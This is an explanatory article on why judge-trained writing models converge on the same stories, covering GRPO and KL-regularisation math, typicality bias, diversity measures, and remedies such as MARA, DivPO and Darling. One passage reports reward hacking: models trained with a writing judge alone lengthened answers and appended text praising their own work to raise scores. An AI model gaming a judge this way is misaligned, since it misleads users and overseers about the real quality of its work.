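# Keeping writing models varied when they are trained to please a judge

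## How writing models are trained against a judge and why their outputs converge

A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce a different story every time. But current chatbots often write a second story with the same hero, setting and structure as the first. Researchers call this mode collapse, which means that a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers when many good ones exist.

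A writing model starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text by training on very large collections of it. Post-training then tunes the base model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. A program can check answers that are right or wrong, as in arithmetic, but it can't check a poem that way, so developers use a judge, which is a language model or purpose-built reward model that scores a piece of writing or picks the better of two. Training against a judge raises the scores but also tends to lower output diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ.

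*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) shows how little the resulting stories can vary. Hamilton and Mimno gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the open OLMo 7B Thinking) five bare requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words: three names (Elias, Mara, Elara), seven occupations (keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian, conductor), and "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2% of the stories. More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Lighthouses were common in all four models' stories, but the most common name depended on the model. "Elias" occurred 10,752 times per million words in Gemini's stories and 9 times in Claude's, while GPT-5.4-Mini mostly wrote about Mara and OLMo about Elara.

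The obvious explanation is imitation, and it fails. Hamilton and Mimno compared their stories with 2,700 novels from 2007 to 2021. Because the Allen Institute for AI releases the data behind OLMo 3, they could search that model's training text as well. These are occurrences per million words:

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | OLMo 3 pretraining fiction | OLMo 3 post-training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
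| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The column for generated stories combines all four models. OLMo on its own uses "Elara" about 6,600 times per million words, about sixty times the rate in its post-training stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, under 4%, contain any of the eleven words, though the share rises with each training stage. It is 3.0% in the data for supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and 8.0% in the data for direct preference optimization (DPO), where it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. It reaches 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

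Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content that fill much of the post-training fiction, which would leave the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. For the preference pairs, they counted only the winning stories, so their count can't show whether lighthouse stories won more often than they lost. Still, the frequencies rule out simple copying, so some step in training turns a minor pattern into a dominant one.

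### The training loop

In each round of judge-based reinforcement learning, the developer samples a group of drafts from the model for a single writing prompt. The judge scores each draft. An update then changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring drafts more probable and low-scoring drafts less probable, and the process repeats with the next prompt.

A common way to do the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It grades each draft against its own group. If the drafts have scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of draft $i$ is

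$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

A positive advantage raises the draft's probability and a negative one lowers it. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the score differences, which matters for creative work. Scores of 4, 6 and 8 give advantages of about −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and so do scores of 8.00, 8.01 and 8.02. A group of nearly equal drafts therefore changes the model as strongly as a group with a clear winner, in a direction set by whatever small habit of the judge separated the scores. The formula also has no term for similarity between drafts, so a draft that repeats another's plot gets the same advantage as one with a new plot if the judge scores them equally.

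*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Tencent with university partners. The system's main judge is a reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the human choices likely under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. A separate checker, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, lists the prompt's explicit demands (such as a word limit, a format or a required opening line) and passes a draft only if it meets all of them.

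RLMR combines the two signals inside the group. In the paper's worked example there are three drafts with writing scores that add up to 19, and the only draft that breaks a constraint has a score of 8. Untouched, it would sit above the group mean of 6.3, and GRPO would reinforce it. RLMR subtracts a penalty $\delta$ that is just large enough to push every violator a chosen margin $m$ below the new mean:

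$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max}^{\text{vio}} + n\,m - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of drafts, $k$ is the number of violators and $r_{\max}^{\text{vio}}$ is the best score among the violators. With $m = 1$, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. This lowers the violating draft's score from 8 to 4 and the mean to 5, so the draft now has a negative advantage.

RLMR works by the usual measures. It raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on WritingBench, which Claude 4 Sonnet grades, from 6.14 to 7.93, and its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 83.36% to 86.65%. Liao and colleagues also report a win rate of 72.75% in pairwise comparisons by human experts. But all of these tests grade single answers, so a model that always gave the same excellent answer to a prompt would do as well as one that could give a hundred different excellent answers.

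In the same experiments, training with the writing judge alone raised the judge's scores the most, but it also lengthened the average answer to more than 1,400 tokens and lowered IFEval accuracy to 80.41%. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises because of features the judge overrates. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports similar behavior in a model trained using GRPO with a plain scoring judge. Its answers were about 45% longer than those of a model whose judge compared drafts in pairs, and it added seven times as much text at the end explaining or praising its own work.

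### How a small bias becomes a large one

Developers commonly restrain reward hacking with a KL penalty, a cost for moving the trained model's probabilities away from those of a reference model. The reference can be the base model or the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the reference gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi$ for the model in training. The training objective is then

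$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over texts from the trained model, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution, known from the work of Rafailov and colleagues on DPO:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

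$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. We can show that $\pi^*$ is the optimum by rewriting the objective as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice of $\pi$ is $\pi^*$.

If two stories earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. A judge that scores equally good texts equally would therefore preserve the model's variety among them. But the formula divides reward differences by $\beta$ and then exponentiates them. When $\beta$ is 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a story's relative odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Training therefore magnifies even a slight, consistent bias in the judge.

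Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that one such leaning is nearly universal. They name it typicality bias: a rater's preference for familiar, predictable text over equally good unfamiliar text. The psychology behind it is old. People tend to like what they have met before, and they tend to take text that is easy to process for better and truer text. To put this into the reward, the paper uses the base model's own log-probability as a stand-in for familiarity:

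$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + q(x,y) + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $q(x,y)$ is the true quality of the text, the weight $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. Now substitute this into the closed-form optimum. The noise cancels against the same factor in $Z(x)$. The bias term becomes $\exp(\alpha \log\pi_{\text{ref}}/\beta)$, which is simply $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, and it multiplies the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already there:

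$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

With any positive bias, $\gamma$ is greater than one, and raising probabilities to such a power widens the gaps between them.

Suppose there are three equally good stories, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With no bias, they keep those shares. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, which sum to 0.244, so the new shares are about 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. The third story is as good as the others, but it used to appear once in ten requests and now appears about once in 240.

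Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether $\alpha$ is positive using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response to which a base model assigned higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the reference and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. Raising a response's typicality from one standard deviation below average to one above increased its chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimate was slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

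That is good evidence that the bias exists but weaker evidence of its size, because equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A response can deserve a higher rating for being clearer or better organised and also be more probable under a base model, and the regression would count the whole effect as bias. The ratings also concern helpfulness rather than literary merit.

The regression and the derivation also differ in scale, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 500-token story, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is only 0.00114 on the total. With $\beta = 0.01$, that makes $\gamma$ about 1.1, whereas plugging in 0.57 directly would make it 58. An exponent of 1.1 is a mild cooling, far from a collapse. The derivation establishes the direction of the effect, but the effect's strength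 in a given training run is hard to infer from HelpSteer because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can enlarge a small bias again when drafts are close in quality.

### Whether model judges share the bias

The HelpSteer raters were people, and RLMR's reward model also learned from people, so it could have inherited their preferences. But much current training and most current evaluation use language models as judges. There is evidence that these judges also favour predictable prose, though that evidence has grown more complicated in 2026.

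Predictability is usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of a model's average negative log probability per token. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka and Takahashi, 2024) found that model judges rate low-perplexity text higher than human evaluators do, whether or not the judge wrote it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues repeated their check on four more preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4 rather than people. Across the four, the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. They did not match pairs on quality, so part of the excess may just reflect better writing.

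*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) takes the closest look at fiction. It compares 100 human stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum with 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and a Llama-3.3-70B judge rated the stories blind on eleven aspects of creativity. The human ratings differed significantly on only two of the eleven aspects, authenticity and elaboration, and favored the AI stories on both. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven and gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six of them, including originality and overall creativity. Its scores on every aspect fell as perplexity rose, most clearly for novelty and originality, where one might hope that less predictable text would score higher.

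Some of that correlation probably reflects the gap between the human and AI stories. The correlation remained negative among the human stories alone. Among the AI stories alone, it was very weak and, if anything, positive, though so many of them had perfect scores that there was little variation to explain.

These studies look at finished models, while *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tests whether post-training itself creates judges' taste for predictable stories. It followed two 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from base model through fine-tuning and DPO. The model at each stage wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable. Measured with a base model from the other family, surprise per token fell by 7.0 to 9.2% for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% for Zephyr. The models' judgments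 hardly changed. When asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point over its base model's, and the data allow for growth of at most about five points on the pairs that differed most.

Training that narrows a model's writing does not necessarily narrow its preferences as a judge. Among the OLMo-2 judges, the base model most clearly favoured predictable stories, by roughly two and a half points on an average pair, while Zephyr's judges showed no such preference. The result covers only ten prompts and two small, fairly old model families. The judges were all prompted language models, and a dedicated reward model like RLMR's might behave differently.

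Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to make pairs of stories that were equal in quality but differed in predictability, and could not. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made stories less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a river is on the map but has not existed for centuries. The two authors read eight pairs blind and preferred the more predictable story in six, so a judge with the same preference may be partly right.

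### Convergence before any judge

Judges cannot be the only cause of convergence, because much of it appears before training involves a judge. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found that answers from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and that DPO and reinforcement learning made them only slightly more so.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Base on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which touched the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The tuned model still favoured one image for four of the five topics, such as a river for time. The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When that metaphor used the model's existing favourite, the image's share of the answers rose to between 48 and 92%. When it used the sixth most common image, that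 image's share stayed between 1 and 12%. A metaphor the model didn't already tend to use, such as time as a sandwich, had no visible effect. The model adopted the unusual time metaphor only after the training data included five to seven copies of it.

This helps explain the puzzle of Elias. If one example can tip a model towards an answer it already favours, then 3,053 stories are plenty, and their small share of the data is less strange. But the base model has to favour "Elias" already, and nobody has shown that it does. Hamilton and Mimno counted how often the name appears across whole collections of text, which can be very different from the probability a base model gives it straight after a request for a story. Fortier and colleagues also report from a preliminary analysis that frequency in the pretraining data does not by itself predict which answers come to dominate.

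The typicality derivation depends on the same missing fact. It describes how training sharpens what the reference model already favours, so if the base model rarely writes about Elara, sharpening it will not produce her. But if fine-tuning first makes her a modest favourite, and the fine-tuned model then serves as the reference for reinforcement learning, a small bias in the judge could turn that modest preference into a strong one. This sequence fits the published numbers but remains a conjecture.

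### Measuring variety

Any claim about lost or regained variety depends on the measure, and the common measures can disagree outright.

The simplest measures of diversity count words. A distinct-n score is the number of different sequences of $n$ consecutive words in a text or set of texts, divided by the total number of such sequences. It measures lexical diversity, the variety of words and short phrases. Long texts inevitably repeat words, so the raw score falls as texts get longer, which is a serious flaw when judge-trained models write longer texts. The expectation-adjusted version that Tutone and colleagues use instead divides the number of different words by the number expected from $C$ random draws from a vocabulary of size $V$, which is $V[1-((V-1)/V)^C]$.

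Measuring semantic diversity, or variety in meaning, usually requires embeddings. An embedding model maps each text to a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Mean pairwise distance is the average, over all pairs of texts in a set, of one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, starts from the same similarities and estimates how many different items a set effectively contains. One fills an $n \times n$ table $K$ with the similarity of every text to every other, divides it by $n$, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and computes

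$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is 1 if all $n$ texts are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. Another version handles items with unequal probabilities. If the three equally good stories above are wholly dissimilar, this version's score drops from 2.5 stories to 1.5 when $\gamma$ goes from 1 to 3.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical count, treating two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as one. A classifier trained on 1,000 pairs that the authors labelled by hand sorts $k$ answers into groups of equivalents, and the number of groups is the distinct count. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of held-out pairs, so the counts are fairly noisy. Out of ten answers, GPT-4o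 averaged 2.88 distinct ones and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74, but many of its answers were poor, and it scored below GPT-4o on the benchmark's combined measure of novelty and quality.

Two sets of four miniature stories illustrate how the measures differ. The repeated set has two different plots, each appearing twice, word for word: "Elias rescues one drowning sailor" and "Two sisters sell their farm". The reworded set has one plot told four times in different words: "Elias rescues one drowning sailor", "Mara saves a sinking fisherman", "Elara pulls some swimmer ashore" and "Thomas hauls that castaway out". For simplicity, this example assumes a similarity of 0 between the two plots in the repeated set and one third between every pair of stories in the reworded set.

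| Measure | Repeated set | Reworded set |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words / all words | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Distinct count, on NoveltyBench's definition | 2 | 1 |

The reworded set is far more varied than the repeated set when measured by words or by the Vendi score, and mean distance does not distinguish the two. Yet only the repeated set contains a second story. The Vendi score misses this because of the similarity function used to compute it. With a function that compared only plots, the score would be 2 for the repeated set and 1 for the reworded set.

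Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures and separated diversity into three components: variety (how many categories a set contains), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). Mean pairwise distance is the most popular of the 21, but several others beat it on all three components. Graph entropy, which is computed from a graph of the embedded texts, performed best overall. The test sets held 10,000 items each, so the ranking may not hold for a group of eight or sixteen drafts. None of the 21 directly measures narrative diversity, which is the variety in plot, emotional course, point of view and other choices that shape a whole story.

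A measure of variety also needs a scope. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) distinguishes repetition within one model, where repeated samples contain the same ideas, from repetition across models, where separately trained systems give similar answers. It adds a third kind, repetition across texts that people write with AI help, and cites a study by Padmakumar and He in which essays written with an aligned model were less varied in meaning than essays written with a base model. Reducing one kind of repetition may not reduce the others. For example, a model may give a user five different stories in one response but give every other user the same five. Switching models varies some features but not others. In Hamilton and Mimno's data, a reader who switched from Gemini to GPT-5.4-Mini would mostly see characters named Mara instead of Elias, but would still see lighthouses.

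## Rewarding drafts that differ from the others in their group

Ordinary training against a judge doesn't reward a draft for being different from the others, so a model that wrote the same excellent story every time would keep earning top scores. Some researchers conclude that variety has to be part of the reward. They argue that better optimization can't restore it, because convergence is the correct solution to the problem developers have set.

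### Why a quality-only objective concentrates

The mathematical case comes from GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They suppose that training works perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and work out what the finished model would write. Their starting point is the closed-form optimum from the previous section. For any two texts $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $R(y_1)$ and $R(y_2)$, it implies

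$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a text's relative odds by $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$, instead of the 7.4 in the previous section's example. If the two texts were about equally likely under the reference model, users would never see the lower-scoring one, even though the judge rated it almost as highly.

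If two stories earn the same reward, training leaves the reference model's odds between them unchanged, whatever the value of $\beta$. Loosening the KL penalty therefore can't make a good story that the reference model rarely writes more likely relative to an equally rewarded one that it writes often.

When the rarer text also has the higher reward, $\beta$ determines which of the two dominates. In one of the paper's simulations, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and a rarer one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely after training only if $\beta$ is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The rarer answer is more likely below that value, and the common one is more likely above it.

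Many researchers had hoped to avoid this by reversing the KL penalty, so that it penalizes the model for giving low probability to texts that are likely under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the reversed penalty has a different optimum, but that this optimum also concentrates when $\beta$ is small and never raises the probability of the rarer of two equally good texts relative to the other.

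*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict all this. The two results are compatible because they define collapse differently. The KL-regularized optimum gives some probability to every text that the reference model could write, so it never collapses in the strict sense of ruling texts out. But a probability of $10^{-43}$ satisfies that definition, and a text that unlikely will almost certainly not appear when someone asks for ten stories.

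GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the optimum itself is varied. The developer sets a quality threshold. Among the drafts that pass it, MARA picks the one that the reference model finds most probable and calls it the anchor, $z$. Every passing draft $y$ then gets the reward

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big),$$

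and drafts below the threshold keep their original scores. Putting this reward into the optimum cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and leaves $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\exp(R(z)/\beta)$, which is the same for every passing text. Take the three equally good stories from the previous section, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.05$, MARA adds nothing to the first story's reward, 0.035 to the second's and 0.090 to the third's, and each story's share becomes one third.

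MARA does this without measuring similarity, which is convenient but limits it. Its target gives equal probability to every good *text*, not to every good plot. If there are a thousand times as many good ways to word a lighthouse story as a story about a farm sale, a model that reached this target perfectly would still write mostly about lighthouses.

In a simple test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. Across many penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the untrained model already preferred. Many of the MARA runs gave the two answers almost equally often. In theory, equal rewards should have preserved the untrained model's odds, so the optimum can't fully explain why the ordinary runs collapsed to one answer.

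*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the additional pressure to how probabilities change when a model maximizes its average reward. It proposes dividing each reward by the model's current probability of producing that outcome. Rare outcomes then count for more each time they appear, which cancels out their rarity and makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards.

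MARA's results are much weaker on creative requests than on the number task. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests and tested it on NoveltyBench. The number of distinct answers was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO, and 4.14 or 4.62 after MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the larger gain is notable. The average distance between the answers' embeddings fell from 0.220 to 0.193 under GRPO, and MARA did no better, at 0.186 and 0.193. The argument that the usual objective concentrates the model's output is sound, but rewarding improbable text has so far recovered little semantic diversity.

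### Changing the preference pairs

An alternative is to compare the drafts with one another and reward the unusual ones. Two methods from 2025 do this with the preference pairs used in DPO.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which answers go into a training pair. Standard DPO training often pairs the answer that the reward model scores highest with the one it scores lowest. The paper's method, DivPO, first sets aside a band of high-scoring answers and a band of low-scoring ones. It then picks the most unusual answer in the top band as the winner and the most typical answer in the bottom band as the loser. An answer can count as unusual because it is improbable under the model, because it uses words that are rare in the pool of answers, or because a language model given the pool labels it unusual.

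Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people. Before DivPO training, the model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. DivPO raised the variety of names, cities and occupations by up to 45.6% over ordinary DPO when both methods sampled new answers during training. They also report a 74.6% increase in story diversity with similar win rates, though one of their story tasks asked only for five keywords to go with a title.

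Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep the same preference pairs but multiply each pair's training loss by the winning text's deviation, which is its average distance from the other texts written for the same prompt. The model then learns most from good texts that are unlike the rest. The researchers apply this to DPO and to ORPO, a related method that needs no reference model.

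### How Darling works

Darling, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, builds the comparison into GRPO. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe the method, which has four steps:

1. The model writes eight drafts for a prompt, and a reward model scores each one.
2. A classifier judges whether pairs of drafts are equivalent in meaning and sorts the drafts into clusters. Li and colleagues trained it on the human labels behind NoveltyBench but extended its reading limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens, so that it could handle longer texts.
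3. Each draft gets a diversity share, which is the fraction of the other drafts that lie outside its cluster. If two of four jokes about programming both turn on the double meaning of "bug", each of those two has a share of 2/3, and the other two jokes, if they are unlike anything else in the group, have a share of 1.
4. The reward is the quality score multiplied by the diversity share, and the GRPO update uses this product in place of the quality score.

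Darling also changes GRPO itself. It averages the loss over all tokens in the group, because the usual draft-by-draft averaging favors long answers. It also subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They compared Darling with plain GRPO, DivPO and GRPO-Unlikeliness. The last of these, which He, Fried and Welleck developed for mathematical proofs, gives larger rewards to drafts the model was unlikely to write. In the table, AlpacaEval covers general requests, and the Arena-Hard column covers only that test's creative writing prompts. GPT-4o judged both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged EQ-Bench, a creative writing test that gives models ratings like those in chess. The last two columns come from NoveltyBench.

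| Model and training | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Arena-Hard creative win rate (%) | EQ-Bench rating | Distinct answers | Distinct four-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.9 | 7.1 | 636 | 5.28 | 93.9 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 659 | 2.08 | 92.8 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 54.4 | 639 | 4.34 | 94.1 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6 | 59.5 | 724 | 3.53 | 93.2 |
| Darling | 55.2 | 68.8 | 905 | 5.49 | 96.0 |
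| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 44.6 | 17.7 | 737 | 2.95 | 91.7 |
| GRPO | 73.3 | 89.7 | 1261 | 2.31 | 94.6 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 69.5 | 84.2 | 1346 | 3.15 | 95.2 |
| Darling | 80.4 | 91.2 | 1531 | 4.26 | 95.3 |

GRPO cut the 8B model's number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08. With Darling, the number was slightly above the starting level, and the judges gave better scores. Under GRPO, the share of distinct four-word sequences (last column) fell by only about one percentage point, so a developer who tracked only lexical diversity would hardly have noticed the loss of variety.

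Li and colleagues then changed the 8B model's training one part at a time. They tried a lexical reward, which measures a draft's diversity as the share of its four-word sequences that appear in no other draft. They also ran each version with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Reward | Divides by standard deviation? | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard creative (%) | Distinct answers |
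|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only (GRPO) | Yes | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality only | No | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality × lexical diversity | Yes | 48.5 | 65.3 | 2.79 |
| Quality × lexical diversity | No | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 |
| Quality × diversity share | Yes | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Quality × diversity share (Darling) | No | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

The lexical reward did as well as Darling with the judges but recovered less than half of the distinct answers that GRPO had lost. A draft can earn the full lexical reward by retelling another draft's plot in new words.

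More surprisingly, the diversity share raised the distinct count by 1.27 with division by the standard deviation and by 3.21 without it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the division magnifying tiny score differences, as described in the previous section. A reward model's scores are often close together, so many of those differences are noise.

This also weakens one of the paper's main claims, that rewarding diversity improves quality because the model explores more. On the creative writing prompts, Darling beat GRPO by 7.7 points, but GRPO gained 7.0 of those points just from dropping the division. The remaining 0.7 is well within the margin of error of 3 to 4 points. On AlpacaEval, rewarding diversity added another 2.6 points. The ablation doesn't include EQ-Bench, where Darling's lead over GRPO was largest.

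Multiplying the quality and diversity signals had little advantage over adding them. When Li and colleagues put the two on a common scale and added them, the model gave 5.23 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 under multiplication, and did about equally well on creative writing. They preferred multiplication mainly because it has no mixing weight to tune.

### When a weaker draft wins

Suppose six of eight drafts share a plot and score 0.9, while the other two each have a unique plot and score 0.6. Each of the six differs from two of the seven other drafts, so its diversity share is 2/7. The two unique drafts differ from all seven others, so their share is 1.

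| | Six drafts with a shared plot | Two unique drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Advantage on quality alone | +0.075 | −0.225 |
| Diversity share | 2/7 | 1 |
| Quality × diversity share | 0.257 | 0.600 |
| Advantage under Darling | −0.086 | +0.257 |

As in Darling, the advantages here are not divided by the standard deviation. Training on quality alone makes the shared plot more common and the unique plots rarer, while Darling does the opposite. The unique drafts would have come out ahead even with a quality score of 0.3, because they need only exceed 0.257.

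That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a seventh copy of a good story adds little for a reader who wants a choice. The bonus also shrinks as the rare plots become common, so the shift toward them eventually stops. Suppose the model has only two plots, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and writes the better one with probability $p$. On average, the diversity share is $1-p$ for a draft with the better plot and $p$ for a draft with the weaker one. The two rewards are equal when $0.9(1-p) = 0.6p$, which gives $p = 0.6$. If we ignore the KL penalty, training settles on the weaker plot for 40% of drafts, and average quality drops from 0.9 to 0.78. A reader who wants several stories might accept that drop, but it doesn't benefit someone who wants only one good story.

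The trade-off between quality and originality also depends on where zero falls on the reward model's scale. That point is arbitrary for models trained on pairwise comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score makes no difference to ordinary GRPO, which subtracts the mean, but in the example with two plots the same change moves Darling's balance from 60:40 to nearly 51:49. Negative scores are worse, because multiplying by the diversity share then penalizes originality. A unique draft with a score of −2 keeps the full −2, while a draft with the same score and a diversity share of 2/7 gets only −0.57.

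Another weakness appears when all eight drafts in a group are equivalent. Every diversity share is then zero, which makes every reward zero, so the model learns nothing from that group about variety or quality.

These details may help explain why Darling did poorly when Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) retrained it as a baseline in *Creative Priming*. Their own method has a second model write a short hint before each answer. They trained Qwen3-8B with Darling and collected 64 answers to each NoveltyBench prompt. Judged quality rose from 90.5 to 93.6 out of 100, but the mean distance between embeddings (times 100) fell from 12.3 to 11.7. The number of distinct answers rose only from 18.1 to 20.5, which is within the margin of error.

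Albalak and colleagues describe all their models as using the standard GRPO advantage, which divides by the standard deviation. In Li and colleagues' ablation, that division removed most of Darling's gain. Albalak and colleagues also multiplied by raw scores from a different reward model, which could have been negative. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the base model and training prompts were different too. At the least, Darling's success with Llama doesn't automatically carry over to other setups.

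The same experiments included Diversified GRPO, which Albalak and colleagues adapted from Chung and colleagues' weighting. It multiplies each draft's quality score, which is between 0 and 1, by the draft's mean embedding distance from the rest of its group. Embedding distance rose to 26.0 and the distinct count to 37.1, while quality fell to 87.5.

### Counting answers and comparing pairs

Variety is easier to reward when the good answers can be listed. In *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues train Qwen2.5 models to pick an item from a list, with a reward that falls as an item becomes more frequent in the group. For a list of $L$ items, a valid answer that makes up a fraction $f$ of the group's valid answers earns $1 - (f - 1/L)$, and an invalid answer earns −1. If the list is Paris, Rome and London, and six of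 eight drafts pick Paris while two pick Rome, each Paris earns 0.58 and each Rome 1.08. Even an item that fills the whole group earns $1/L$, so a valid answer always earns more than an invalid one, which most rewards for difference don't guarantee.

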